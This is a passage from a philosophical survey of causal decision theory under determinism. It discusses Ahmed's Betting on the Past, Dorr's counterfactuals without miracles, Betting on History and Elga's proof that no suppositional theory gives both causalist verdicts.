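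According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed instead uses Betting on the Past to support taking one box, arguing that the similar choice of Bet 2 is rational. The similarity alone therefore doesn't show which choice is rational, only that a person should treat the two cases alike unless she can find a relevant difference.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed gives two reasons for thinking that his case is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were infallible, but everyone he asked in seminars and pubs preferred Bet 2. This included causalists, who insisted that CDT did not really recommend Bet 1. Second, Newcomb's problem is far-fetched. Richard Jeffrey joked that only a "space cadet" could seriously believe in such a predictor, and a causalist might not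 mind if CDT gave space cadets bad advice. But many ordinary people believe in both determinism and free choice, and CDT ought to work for them.

The second reason makes the case harder to ignore but doesn't show that the advice is bad. The first is some evidence, but the value of an informal poll depends on how the question is worded, and Schwarz has a serious complaint about that.

A more promising difference is certainty. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually described as highly reliable but not infallible, so a player who takes both boxes may hope to be one of the few who leave with $1,001,000, whereas Alice can't hope to be an exception.

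But the causalist argument never relied on that hope. Lewis explicitly held that a player should take the thousand however reliable the prediction is. It would be odd to think that Alice should take Bet 1 if she were 99.9999% sure that P matched her choice, but switch to Bet 2 once she became certain.

Ahmed's objection does not depend on certainty. In a variant with chancy laws, a proposition Q about the distant past is 20% likely given that Alice raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. EDT values raising at 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20 and lowering at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = $0.20, while CDT prefers raising because it pays $2 more whether or not Q is true. Ahmed uses this variant against causalists who would rather deny free will under determinism than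 give up CDT. They would have to say that evidence for these chancy laws is also evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us. But the variant looks much more like an ordinary Newcomb problem with a fallible predictor, so a committed two-boxer is unlikely to find it embarrassing.

### When the outcome is known in advance

Choices made with foreknowledge also test whether certainty matters. In these cases, an agent knows something about the future because the future event caused her to know it. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such choices raise no new problem for CDT. He imagines an oracle whose reports about the future are as reliable as a normal person's reports about the past.

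Gallow starts with a case that involves certainty but no oracle. Two boxes each contain $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take the left box, and $10 if he expected her to take the right one. She is certain that he predicted correctly. EDT requires her to take the left box, and she would be willing to pay up to $90 to do so. CDT ranks the boxes equally because their contents are the same. Gallow says the left box is tempting because we confuse control over what we should *believe* with control over what is the case. He suggests imagining that you can see into the boxes while a friend chooses. Whether both hold $100 or both hold $10, a friend who pays $90 to take the left one is throwing money away.

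Two presents are under a Christmas tree, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent must put a decorative sticker on one of them, and the oracle tells her that the present she chooses will be the one with the toy. Even if she wants the toy, CDT treats putting the sticker on her own present and putting it on her sister's as equally good, since the sticker can't change what is already inside.

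In 2016, Hitchcock proposed a theory that requires Alice to put it on her own. In CDT, one takes the oracle's news into account and then supposes an act. Hitchcock's theory reverses that order. Gallow sides with CDT for the same reason as in the case of the boxes. If he is right, Alice has no reason to give up $9 to get good news about 10 million BC.

However, he agrees that a known loss is sometimes a decisive reason to refuse a bet. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and the oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. If a version of CDT uses the coin's objective chances, it values the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 and recommends it, which Gallow calls terrible advice. He therefore requires that facts causally independent of the choice stay the same when the agent supposes that she chooses differently. The coin lands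 tails whether or not she bets, so the bet is worth −$50 and she should refuse it.

Before she decides anything, this agent is certain that the coin will land tails, whereas Alice is certain to lose only *given* that she takes Bet 1. If Alice is leaning towards Bet 2, she thinks P is probably true, so she thinks Bet 1 would probably win $10 if she took it. An agent can therefore refuse the coin bet because of the known loss and still take Bet 1.

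Gallow gives another case in which the loss is certain only given the choice. The agent must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white one, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white one, she wins and loses nothing. The oracle says that whichever coin she flips will land tails, so she is certain to lose $90 given that she flips the black coin. But if she flips the white one, the oracle's report was about that coin and is no evidence of how the black one would have landed, so she has turned down a bet with an expected value of $30. If b is her credence that she will flip the black coin, the expected value of flipping it under CDT is 30 − 120b dollars. CDT therefore recommends the black coin when b is below 25% and the white coin when b is above 25%.

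Gallow regards this instability as a real but familiar fault in CDT. It also arises when someone must flee to one of two cities, knowing that Death is waiting in the one he predicted she would choose. Alice's case does not have this instability, because Bet 1 stays $9 ahead whatever she expects to do.

His arguments are harder to apply to determinism, though. Suppose Alice's friend knows the state of the world in 10 million BC. Bet 1 pays more whatever that state was, so the friend seems to have good reason to recommend it. But a friend who also knows the laws can work out which bet Alice will take. If P is true, the friend would be recommending a bet that Alice could take only if a law failed. Gallow's remedy for the coin bet has a similar problem, because the past and the laws are both causally independent of Alice's choice, and she cannot choose differently if both stay the same. Determinism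 therefore raises a problem for CDT that an oracle doesn't.

### Price on what Lewis should say

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, thinks that foreknowledge does cause trouble, at least for Lewis. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, a person who knows the objective chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to that chance. Lewis made an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, such as a crystal ball's report of how a coin will land. Someone with that evidence should follow it instead of the chance.

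Price imagines a bet on a fair coin. Betting on heads wins $100 if the coin lands heads, betting on tails wins $50 if it lands tails, and a losing bet costs nothing. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. But Satan truthfully adds that when the agent bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Going by this evidence, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50.

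If she has to bet, the evidence gives her an unconditional credence of 0.99 in tails, and Lewis can recommend that she bet on tails. If she can also decline to bet, which pays nothing, the evidence only indicates how likely tails is *given that she bets*, and Lewis insisted that CDT must not use credences conditional on the agent's act. Price takes her unconditional credence in tails to be 0.5, so on his view CDT recommends heads.

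Price concludes that Lewis has three bad options. Recommending heads in both versions conflicts with his view of inadmissible evidence. Recommending tails in both conflicts with his CDT. Recommending tails in one and heads in the other makes the right bet depend on whether she is allowed to refuse free money, which she would never do anyway. Lewis wrote that he had no firm views about foreknowledge cases and thought them harder than Newcomb's problem. Price doesn't think Lewis can simply set them aside, because Newcomb's problem is an extraordinary case too.

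This argument matters for Alice because the causalist's defence of Bet 1 depends on the difference between conditional and unconditional credences, and adding a pointless option seems to turn one into the other. But the causalist has a fairly good reply. The agent can see that refusing would be silly, so she should be confident that she will bet, which makes her unconditional credence in tails high too. If she is 90% sure that she will bet, that credence is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. CDT recommends tails whenever she is more than about 34% sure that she will bet. However, someone who thinks, as Price does, that deliberation crowds out prediction cannot give this reply, and the reply makes CDT's advice depend on what the agent expects herself to do.

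Unlike in Alice's case, the choice between bets on the coin is no evidence about which bet will win, because tails is 99% likely either way. To get a closer parallel, Price puts the coin into Newcomb's problem. A coin toss at midnight will decide whether the opaque box contains a million dollars. Tails fills the box, and Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of those who take only that box and heads for 99% of those who take both. A causalist can repeat the usual argument that the player would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, however the coin lands. Price recognises that some causalists may hold to this argument, and in reply he questions whether the toss really is causally independent of the player's choice.

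### Could the choice affect the past?

Price suggests understanding causation through its role in guiding agents. Roughly, an event B depends causally on an event A if someone with an expert grasp of the evidence, deciding whether to bring about A, would treat A as making a difference to the probability of B. On this view, a player who takes one box does causally influence whether the million is there, so CDT agrees with EDT that she should take one box.

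*Causal Decision Theory is false* considers a related view, the agency theory of causation, which Price developed with Peter Menzies in 1993. On this theory, B depends causally on A if the two remain correlated when we assume that a free agent can bring A about directly. Alice's bet and P do remain correlated under this assumption, so she influences P. CDT should then treat P as certain to be true if she took Bet 2 and certain to be false if she took Bet 1, so it recommends Bet 2.

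Ahmed replies that such a theory would make every human action a cause of all the past events that determined it. He could accept that some strange quantum phenomena involve backwards causation, but he thinks a theory on which this happens whenever anyone acts is no longer about causation. He suggests that our ordinary concept of causation has to help us pick out what we can manipulate, trace continuous processes, predict and explain, so a theory based on just one of these uses is likely to leave something out. He admits that he has no further argument against anyone who accepts the consequence. For such a person, his example shows that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

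That is a lot to accept to avoid losing one dollar. It would also remove the reason most causalists had for their view, since the argument for taking both boxes assumes that a player's choice doesn't affect a prediction already made.

### Are these the right columns?

Other defences object to the payoff table rather than to any claim about causation. Since Alice is certain of determinism, she is certain that she won't take Bet 1 while P is true, or Bet 2 while P is false. Perhaps these outcomes are not open to her, and the table should have a single column in which Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. CDT would then recommend Bet 2.

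Ahmed answers in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that a causalist cannot drop the other outcomes. Before she decides, Alice gives some credence to P being true and her taking Bet 2. In that case, on the small-miracle account, P would still have been true had she taken Bet 1. So she must give some weight to winning $10 with Bet 1, even though she is certain that it won't happen. If she left it out, she would no longer be evaluating options by what would happen if she took them. Some causalists have since chosen to do roughly that, including Sandgren and Williamson (2020) in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* and Kment in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, whose revised theories restrict which possibilities count.

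A worse difficulty arises if the states include the laws as well as the past. Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that the reasoning that supports two-boxing also gives a non-zero probability to combinations of an act and a state that contradict each other. A contradiction has no sensible utility, so any expected utility that includes one is undefined. The combination of P and Bet 1 is contradictory only if one adds that the actual laws hold. Otherwise, it describes a world in which a law fails.

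James Joyce's 2016 review of Ahmed's book gives a different reason for doubting the table. As Elga reports it, Joyce argues that no causal dominance argument applies to Betting on the Past, because the candidate states are not independent of the acts. He considers four states, in which P and the laws both hold, only one holds, or neither does. If P is true and the laws hold, Alice takes Bet 2. This state would not have obtained if she had taken Bet 1, so it is not independent of her act.

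Joyce's point is correct about those four states, but Ahmed's table uses only two, P and not-P, and these do pass the test. Alice's payoff depends only on P and her bet, so it isn't obvious why she has to distinguish further states according to the laws. An agent can usually ignore facts that make no difference to what she receives, even if the simple table then doesn't show what it would take for her to win $10. Elga also notes that if one set of states is ruled out, another might still work, although he doubts that looking further would help. Even if Joyce is right, his point only removes an argument for Bet 1 and doesn't supply a causal argument for Bet 2.

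### The wording of the bet

Schwarz argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that most of the intuition for Bet 2 comes from how Ahmed presents the case. Ahmed first describes P as the claim that the past was such as to *cause* Alice to take Bet 2. But this implies that she takes Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. On that reading, P is within her control, and CDT itself recommends Bet 2.

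The more precise wording in Ahmed's article mentions the laws "of the actual world", which Schwarz thinks is ambiguous. He illustrates this with a bet on the claim that everything is just as it actually is. Read in the ordinary way, the claim can't be false, so it is safe to bet on it. But suppose someone who bet on it asks what would have happened had she bet against it. At least her bet would have been different from how it actually is, so the claim seems false in that situation and she seems to have missed a win. CDT therefore seems to advise betting against a logical truth, but only because "actually" has changed its meaning between the two steps. In the same way, a reader may take P to be a claim that is bound to fit whatever Alice does, while in the calculation it is a claim about one particular ancient state.

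The person offering the bets would also need some way to know whom to pay. He can't inspect the year 10 million BC, so presumably he watches Alice's hand and infers whether P is true. In that case the money depends on what she does with her hand, and of course she should lower it. Schwarz notes that Ahmed deals with this problem late in the discussion by suggesting a version without bets.

In that version, she strongly wants the world 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that, together with a specified system of laws, entails that she lowers her hand. She also likes raising her hand. To Schwarz, this looks just like Newcomb's problem. It would be good news if the past had been that way, but she can do nothing about it. She can, however, give herself the small pleasure of raising her hand. Schwarz has no strong intuition about the case, but he leans towards raising the hand.

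This considerably weakens the evidence from seminars and pubs, because the people Ahmed asked may have been thinking of a bet that Alice could control. But it doesn't show that Bet 2 is wrong. In the version without bets, someone who is certain of determinism and of those laws still knows that if she raises her hand, she won't get what she most wants. One-boxers and two-boxers have long disagreed about whether someone should care about that when she can't influence the past.

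### Choosing among pasts

Ahmed ends *Causal Decision Theory is false* by explaining where he thinks CDT goes wrong. Suppose someone is about to bet on a tennis match between Nadal and Federer on clay. An oracle has told her that Federer will win 95% of their future matches, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. She should bet on Nadal, because the narrower class of matches is the relevant one. Ahmed thinks causalists are like someone who bets on Federer, because they judge Bet 1 by how it does across nearby worlds that share a past, including worlds in which a law fails, instead of by how it does in the actual world.

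Alice doesn't know which world is actual. But since she is certain of determinism, she is certain that the world has one sort of past if she takes Bet 1 and another if she takes Bet 2. If Ahmed is right, choosing a bet therefore amounts to selecting among worlds with different pasts, and she should compare the options with their histories included. This doesn't mean that she causes the past to be one way or the other, an idea Ahmed found incredible in the agency theory.

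A causalist will object that the tennis example is easier than Alice's case. The oracle's information about clay is true however the person bets, so it gives her an unconditional reason to back Nadal. Alice gets comparable information about P only by deciding which bet to take. If P is true, she takes Bet 2 and wins $1, but a causalist can point out that Bet 1 would have paid $10 given the same past. Ahmed can answer that she could have won the $10 only if a law of nature had failed, and she was certain that none would.

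## A bet on one exact state of the past

The argument for denying L relies on the small-miracle account, on which L would have failed if the physicist had chosen differently. Some philosophers hold the laws fixed and let the past vary instead. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, argues that if determinism is true and someone had blinked at a moment when she didn't, the laws would have been the same and the world would have been very slightly different at every earlier moment. This view leads to good advice for the physicist about L, but it causes problems for anyone who bets on an exact state of the past.

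### How different would the past have been?

Lewis considered and rejected this view. He thought small differences between two deterministic worlds grow so quickly that the worlds could hardly stay nearly alike for long, so keeping the laws fixed might require a very different history. That would undermine a lot of ordinary reasoning. For example, when we say that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, we assume he would still have eaten his earlier breakfasts.

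Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous. Over any finite period, two worlds that obey the same laws will stay as similar as one likes if they start out similar enough. So some law-abiding worlds stay almost exactly like ours until just before the missing blink. The rapid growth of small differences then helps his case, because it lets these worlds differ a great deal a moment later. For each number on a roulette wheel, the ball lands on that number in some world that is almost exactly like ours until the wheel spins. Neurons seem to be similarly sensitive to tiny differences, so there should also be worlds in which the person blinks.

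This argument draws on a conjecture from statistical mechanics, roughly that a system's large-scale past and future are independent given its large-scale present. But Dorr needs only the much weaker claim that some suitable worlds exist. A few counterfactuals require bigger differences in the past. If a large comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have been on a different path for weeks or years beforehand, though he thinks we could still hold fixed roughly what had happened on Earth.

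Dorr denies that the view makes present choices cause past events, because he thinks counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation. He points out that Lewis can't object to such dependence, since Lewis's own account requires a small miracle shortly before the act, so a little of the past would have been different too. Holding the past fixed right up to the act is worse, because it implies that if a man who was in his kitchen until after noon had started driving to Princeton at noon, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car.

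### Reasons to keep the laws

Dorr's main evidence against small miracles is the case of Frank. On the small-miracle account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water, his career would have been devoted to a mistake. Dorr adds that if Frank came to believe this account, he would have a way to avoid regret. Whenever he did something foolish, he could tell himself that if he hadn't, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. If he cares far more about his career than about the foolish act, he should be glad he did it.

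Frank's decisions would be just as strange. Suppose that he usually buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house, so he expects to buy them today. He is confident that if he didn't buy them, the law would be false and his career wasted, so CDT recommends buying them. If he became confident that he wouldn't buy them, CDT would recommend not buying them. If he converted his opponent Nancy, she would believe the law but wish it were false, so her best option would generally be the one she thought she was least likely to take. If she knew this about herself, she could never become confident that she would do one thing rather than another.

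In *Knowledge, counterfactuals, and determinism*, Goodman (2014) uses a principle about knowledge to argue against the small-miracle account. Suppose that a scientist discovers a deterministic theory by inferring it from her observations. Long afterwards, a fair coin lands tails. It could easily have landed heads, and she would still have reached the theory by the same reasoning. But if she knows the theory, she could not easily have been wrong by reasoning that way. So it can't be that the theory would have been false had the coin landed heads. The small-miracle account implies that it would have been false, and therefore that nobody can discover a true deterministic theory this way, which Goodman finds absurd. He adds that whatever could not easily have been false would still have been true had the coin landed heads. It follows that the distant past would have been different, though not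 necessarily on a large scale.

Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, replaces Lewis's account of counterfactuals with one based on statistical mechanics. The "Mentaculus" combines deterministic laws of motion, the Past Hypothesis that the universe began in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), and a probability distribution over the exact states compatible with that beginning. Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, explains that on this view a person has some influence over the microscopic past but none over the laws.

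Dorr holds fixed the approximate course of history, whereas Loewer holds fixed only the large-scale present and the Past Hypothesis. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces. Loewer's approach then has the odd implication that if someone had raised her arm, Atlantis would probably never have existed. Dorr's version avoids this, so it is the better one to test.

### The effect on the bets

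Suppose again that the physicist's credence in L is 0.98 and that she treats her choice as no evidence about L. If L is true, it would be true whichever option she chose, and likewise if it is false. So

U(endorse) = Cr(L) = 0.98

U(deny) = Cr(not-L) = 0.02

and CDT recommends endorsing L. It does so without becoming EDT. A player in Newcomb's problem should still take both boxes, because whether the opaque box contains a million dollars is a large-scale fact that would be the same whatever she did.

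The view also changes the advice to Alice, who bets on whether the past determined her to take Bet 2. Since the laws would hold either way, P would be true if she took Bet 2 and false if she took Bet 1. Bet 2 would therefore win $1 and Bet 1 would lose $1, so CDT recommends Bet 2, as Ahmed does. Schwarz writes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that he would certainly prefer Dorr's version of CDT to EDT, but he counts this verdict against it because he thinks Alice's choice resembles Newcomb's problem. If he is right, it is odd to advise a player in Newcomb's problem to ignore a prediction written in a notebook, but advise Alice to give up $9 because of a prediction contained in the positions of ancient particles.

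A causalist who shares Ahmed's intuition about Alice will see this as a further advantage. But the view's advice is much harder to defend for another bet on the past.

### Betting on History

Williamson and Sandgren describe an agent who is about to publish a paper on S, the proposition that the universe was once in a particular exact state. Strong arguments and many experiments support S, and her credence in it is just short of 1. She is also convinced that determinism is true. She must either endorse S or deny it. Suppose she wins if what she writes is true. Then she should clearly endorse S.

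If the past would have been different had she chosen differently, CDT permits her to deny S. The proof follows the one for L, with the roles of the past and the laws swapped. Suppose she would win if she endorsed S. There are two cases.

1. *She endorses S.* Then S is true. The closest worlds in which she denies S obey the same laws. If the universe had ever been in that exact state in those worlds, the same history would have followed and she would have endorsed S. She doesn't, so S is false there and her denial is correct.

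2. *She denies S.* Since she would have won by endorsing it, S is true in the closest worlds in which she endorses it. Those worlds obey the actual laws. If S were actually true as well, the same history would have followed here and she would have endorsed S. She doesn't, so S is actually false and her denial is correct.

So if she would win by endorsing S, she would also win by denying it, and denying S has at least as high an expected utility, however confident she is in S. In practice, denying will nearly always have a higher expected utility, because if S is false, it would almost certainly have been false whichever option she chose. A slightly different past is very unlikely to contain exactly that state. If her credence in S is 0.98 and she thinks each choice equally likely, endorsing has an expected utility of 0.49 and denying has 0.51, the same as for endorsing and denying L on the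 small-miracle account.

The small-miracle account gives the right answer about S. It holds the distant past fixed, so endorsing S has a value of 0.98 and denying it has a value of 0.02. Dorr and Goodman have therefore only moved the problem from the laws to the past. The agent who denies S still takes the unlikely side of an even bet on something she cannot causally influence.

### Could anyone have such evidence?

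A defender can point out that hardly any bets on the past are like this one. If a historian bets that a battle took place in 1066, the battle would still have taken place had she bet the other way. The same goes for most bets by geologists and cosmologists. Dorr even allows people to hold fixed the exact positions of a few atoms when discussing those atoms. The trouble arises only if a proposition about the past is so specific that, together with the laws, it settles which bet the agent takes.

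It is hard to see how anyone could have strong evidence for such a proposition. Dorr notes that for a claim about the early universe to settle whether a lectern now has a glass of water on it, the claim would have to specify a huge number of quantities to a preposterous number of decimal places. Ordinary people can't formulate such a claim. Experiments don't seem to help either, because any measurement has a margin of error, and that margin will include states that lead to different choices. So it is doubtful that "numerous experiments" could make someone nearly certain of S. L, by contrast, could be simple enough for a physicist to write down and test.

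Goodman's argument seems to support this defence, but it is about knowledge, and the agent in Betting on History needs only a high credence in S, which can be justified without knowledge. On Goodman's premises, the scientist knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. If the laws and an exact ancient state together entail that the coin will land tails, but it could easily have landed heads, then she could easily have been wrong about the laws or the state, so she can't know both.

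One easy way to become certain of an exact state is to name it. Suppose someone stipulates that "actualistic" stands for whatever exact character the first million years of the universe had. She can then be sure that those years were actualistic. But Dorr points out that if history had been different, the word would have stood for that different character, and her statement would still have been true. So if what counts is whether her sentence is true, she would lose by denying it, and CDT gives the right advice. Naming the state therefore does not produce a counterexample to CDT.

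Theory is a more promising source of evidence than measurement. If the universe began in a very simple state, a physicist might believe in that exact state for the same sorts of reasons she believes in simple laws. Dorr accepts that if people in such a world could grasp both its simple past and its simple laws, some counterfactuals would be as bizarre there as those about Frank's career. But he doubts that such a world could contain people, because people are complicated and it is hard to see how simple laws could produce them from a simple beginning.

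The view can give the agent bad advice even if she isn't nearly certain of S. Suppose her credence in S is only 0.001, and a ticket costs 1 unit of utility and pays 2,000 if S is true. If buying the ticket is no evidence about S, the ticket is worth 0.001 × 2,000 − 1 = 1, so she should buy it. But on Dorr's view, if S is true and she is not going to buy the ticket, S would have been false had she bought it. So if q is her credence that she will buy it, CDT values buying at about 2q − 1, and recommends it only if she is already more than 50% confident that she will. This is the same kind of feedback that Dorr finds implausible in Frank's case. If she refuses the ticket because she doubts that she will buy it, she is turning down a good bet for a bad reason, even though she isn't making an even bet against S.

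### Eccentric values

People could also form beliefs about specific past states by describing them indirectly. Dorr imagines Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern during a particular debate. On his view, if someone had put a glass there, her career would have been devoted to a mistake. He accepts this consequence and finds it much less repugnant than the one about Frank. Lavinia chose to stake her career on a claim about her lectern, so it isn't very odd that her career's success depends on whether someone puts a glass of water there.

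This is a fair reply if the question is which account of counterfactuals better fits ordinary judgements. Many people care about the laws of nature, and almost nobody cares about exact ancient states. But the reply is less convincing as a defence of a decision theory, which should tell people how to pursue whatever they value. An agent can also care about S for an ordinary reason, such as having money at stake. Williamson and Sandgren remark that someone who loses money by denying S will get little comfort from knowing that her theory of counterfactuals fits the way people talk.

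They also reject the reply that Betting on History is too far-fetched to matter. The case is coherent, and they think the correct decision theory never recommends anything irrational. Causalists can't easily disagree, since Newcomb's problem is also far-fetched and many of them adopted CDT because of it.

Dorr defends his version of CDT with a related point, that a way of reasoning can be reliable in realistic cases even if it goes wrong in esoteric ones. That is a good reason to keep using his version in everyday life, and perhaps to prefer it to one that fails for physicists. But CDT is supposed to explain what makes a choice rational, and if its explanation gives the wrong answer about S, the explanation isn't correct just because such bets are rare.

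### Too much control over the past?

If the past would have been different had people chosen differently, they may seem to have too much control over it. Swenson's *Compatibilism and Control over the Past* develops this worry into an argument against compatibilism. In its example, scientists tell James that one of two complete descriptions of the past and the laws is true. On the first, a billionaire gave a large sum to famine relief yesterday and James is about to raise his hand. On the second, the billionaire gave nothing and James is about to keep his hand down. Raising it would be very little trouble for him, but he keeps it down.

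Swenson thinks that if James is free, he seems blameworthy, because he knew that raising his hand would guarantee that the money had gone to famine relief. Yet he can't be blameworthy for this if he had no control over yesterday's donation. Someone might reply that he did, because the billionaire would have donated had he raised his hand. But then people often have such control over the past, and only their ignorance stops them from being responsible for past events.

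Dorr can resist this conclusion. Suppose the second description is true. On his view, if James had raised his hand, the laws would have been the same and the past nearly the same, so the billionaire would still have given nothing. The first description would also have been false, even though it is the only one James has heard of on which he raises his hand. For James to control whether anybody donated yesterday, the past would have to differ on a large scale, which Dorr's view usually avoids. Loewer's version is less able to resist the conclusion, because it lets even large-scale facts about the past vary if they have left no traces.

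The dependence that remains is very small in scale, though it is enough to affect Alice's bet and the bet on S. Dorr can say that this isn't causal control, but he lets it count when people decide what to do, so he still has to explain to Schwarz why it should count.

### Laws that allow only one history

Keeping the laws fixed while varying the past also requires the laws to allow more than one past. Chen calls a theory strongly deterministic if its fundamental laws are compatible with exactly one history of the universe. Under such a theory, anyone whose choice made a difference to the past would also make a difference to the laws. Chen uses this as an objection to Loewer's defence of free will.

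The same trouble arises for the bet on L if L is strongly deterministic. In that case, no possible world in which the physicist chooses differently obeys L, so if L is true, it would have been false had she chosen differently. The argument that she may deny L then works again, this time without assuming that the past would have been the same.

Chen argues that such laws are a serious possibility. He describes a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly divides into branches where different outcomes occur. He combines its deterministic law of motion with a simple law that picks out a single initial state. If this theory makes the same predictions as other quantum theories, no experiment could show whether the laws allow only one history.

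Dorr has a possible answer for universes of this kind. They are so large and varied that if one person had acted differently, perhaps someone else would have had exactly the life she actually has. The overall pattern would then be unchanged, and the same laws could still hold. This answer wouldn't help in a smaller universe with only one history and no such duplicates. Dorr doubts that simple laws and a simple beginning could produce people, which would make that case less worrying. But Chen also describes a toy world in which matter is arranged like the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern that follows from one short formula. Although nobody lives in that world, it shows that a very simple law can allow just one history and still produce a great deal of complexity.

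## Two bets from one set of beliefs: Adam Elga's proof

CDT gives bad advice about L on the small-miracle account and about S on Dorr's view. A causalist might still hope that someone will find a better way of supposing that a person chooses differently, so that CDT gives good advice about every bet of this kind. Ahmed had shown that several versions of CDT fail, but he took them one at a time, which Elga compares to whack-a-mole. Elga's result covers a family of theories, including members of it that nobody has thought of yet.

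### Suppositional theories

Elga calls a decision theory *suppositional* if it values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. In symbols,

U(A) = Σ Cr_A(w) × u(w).

Here w ranges over possible worlds, u(w) is how much the agent values w, and Cr_A is the set of credences she reaches from her actual credences, Cr, by supposing A. Elga puts very few restrictions on Cr_A. It must obey the ordinary rules of probability, give A a probability of 1, and depend only on Cr and A. Two agents with the same credences therefore suppose an option in the same way, even if they want different things.

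The main theories define Cr_A as follows.

- EDT: Cr_A(X) = Cr(X | A).
- Counterfactual CDT: Cr_A(X) = Cr(if A were the case, X would be the case).
- Lewis's CDT: Cr_A(X) = Σ Cr(K) × Cr(X | A & K).

In Lewis's version, the agent keeps her credence in each dependency hypothesis K and works out how likely X is given A and that hypothesis. Weighting the values of worlds by the resulting credences gives his formula, Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K), provided that u(A & K) is itself an average over the worlds where A and K both hold. Elga adds that Lewis's theory is suppositional only if its dependency hypotheses lead to the same Cr_A for agents with the same credences, whatever decision they face.

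### Same beliefs, different wishes

Elga's proof uses two cases. The first is his version of the bet on L, in which the agent raises her hand to endorse L or keeps it down to deny it.

In the second case, *Newcomb on the past*, the agent has the same credences and options but cares about different things. Let R be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. R concerns only the state of the world in 1900, so it can be true even if L is false. She gets a large value M if R is true and a small value T if she keeps her hand down.

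| | R is true | R is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with R in place of the million dollars and T in place of the thousand. According to Elga, the two-boxer's argument requires the agent to be certain that she has no influence over R. It also requires that, among the worlds where R is true, she prefer every one in which she keeps her hand down to every one in which she raises it, and likewise among the worlds where R is false. Newcomb on the past meets these conditions as fully as the original problem does, so a causalist should say that she ought to keep her hand down.

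As in the version of Alice's case without bets, nobody has to discover the state of the past to pay the agent. She also doesn't have to be certain of determinism, since a credence in L slightly above one half is enough for the proof.

Oddly, the agent has the same credences in both cases but different values, so in at least one of them she must be mistaken or unsure about what she values. Elga suggests two replies. Perhaps rationality requires people to pursue what they value even when they don't fully know what that is. Or we can describe her credences using coarser possibilities that leave out her values, so that she makes no mistake in either case.

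Causalists therefore want to say that she should raise her hand in the first case, to endorse L, and keep it down in the second, to collect the bonus.

### The proof

We can sort the possible worlds by whether R and L are true in them. If L and R are both true, she raises her hand, because the state of the world in 1900 and the laws entail that she does. If L is true and R is false, she keeps it down. So two of the eight combinations of R, L and her choice are impossible, and any suppositional theory must give them a probability of zero. The letters a to f stand for the other six probabilities.

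| | R and L | R and not-L | not-R and not-L | not-R and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | c | 0 |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | f | e |

Each row adds up to 1. The proof has three steps.

1. *She should endorse L.* Raising her hand wins if L is true, so its value is a. Keeping it down wins if L is false, so its value is d + f. The first verdict therefore requires

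 d + f < a.

2. *She should take the bonus.* Raising her hand has a value of M(a + b), and keeping it down has a value of (M + T)d + Te + Tf. Since d + e + f = 1, the second of these equals Md + T. The verdict therefore requires M(a + b) < Md + T, or

 a + b − d < T/M.

 A causalist thinks she should take the bonus however small it is compared with the prize, so this must hold for every positive M and T. That is possible only if a + b − d is zero or less, so

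 a ≤ d − b.

3. *Combine the two.* Since d + f is less than a, and a is at most d − b, it follows that d + f < d − b, and so

 f + b < 0.

But f and b are probabilities, so they can't add up to less than zero. No suppositional theory gives both verdicts.

If she raises her hand and L is true, R must also be true. So on the supposition that she raises her hand, R is at least as likely as L. The second verdict requires that R be at least as likely on the supposition that she keeps her hand down as on the supposition that she raises it, since otherwise a large enough prize would make it worth raising her hand. But if R is true and she keeps her hand down, L is false, so she is right to deny it. She is therefore at least as likely to be right if she denies L as if she endorses it. If the theory tells her to take the bonus because she can't affect the past, it must also say that she does at least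 as well by denying L.

We can use the physicist's credences from the earlier example, including 0.98 in L, to show how existing theories fail. Suppose also that if L is false, R is as likely to be true as false, whichever option she chooses.

| | Value of endorsing L (a) | Value of denying L (d + f) | Probability of R if she raises her hand (a + b) | Probability of R if she keeps it down (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
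| EDT | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CDT with small miracles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

EDT gets the first case right but recommends that she raise her hand in the second if the prize is large enough. CDT with small miracles treats R as equally likely whatever she does, so it recommends taking the bonus, but it also recommends denying L. Dorr's view gives the same figures as EDT here.

### Why a better set of states won't help

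Joyce's argument about Betting on the Past and a similar one by Williamson and Sandgren about the bet on L rule out only some sets of states, so a causalist could keep looking for a better set. A second result of Elga's, inspired by an argument of Solomon's, makes that search look hopeless.

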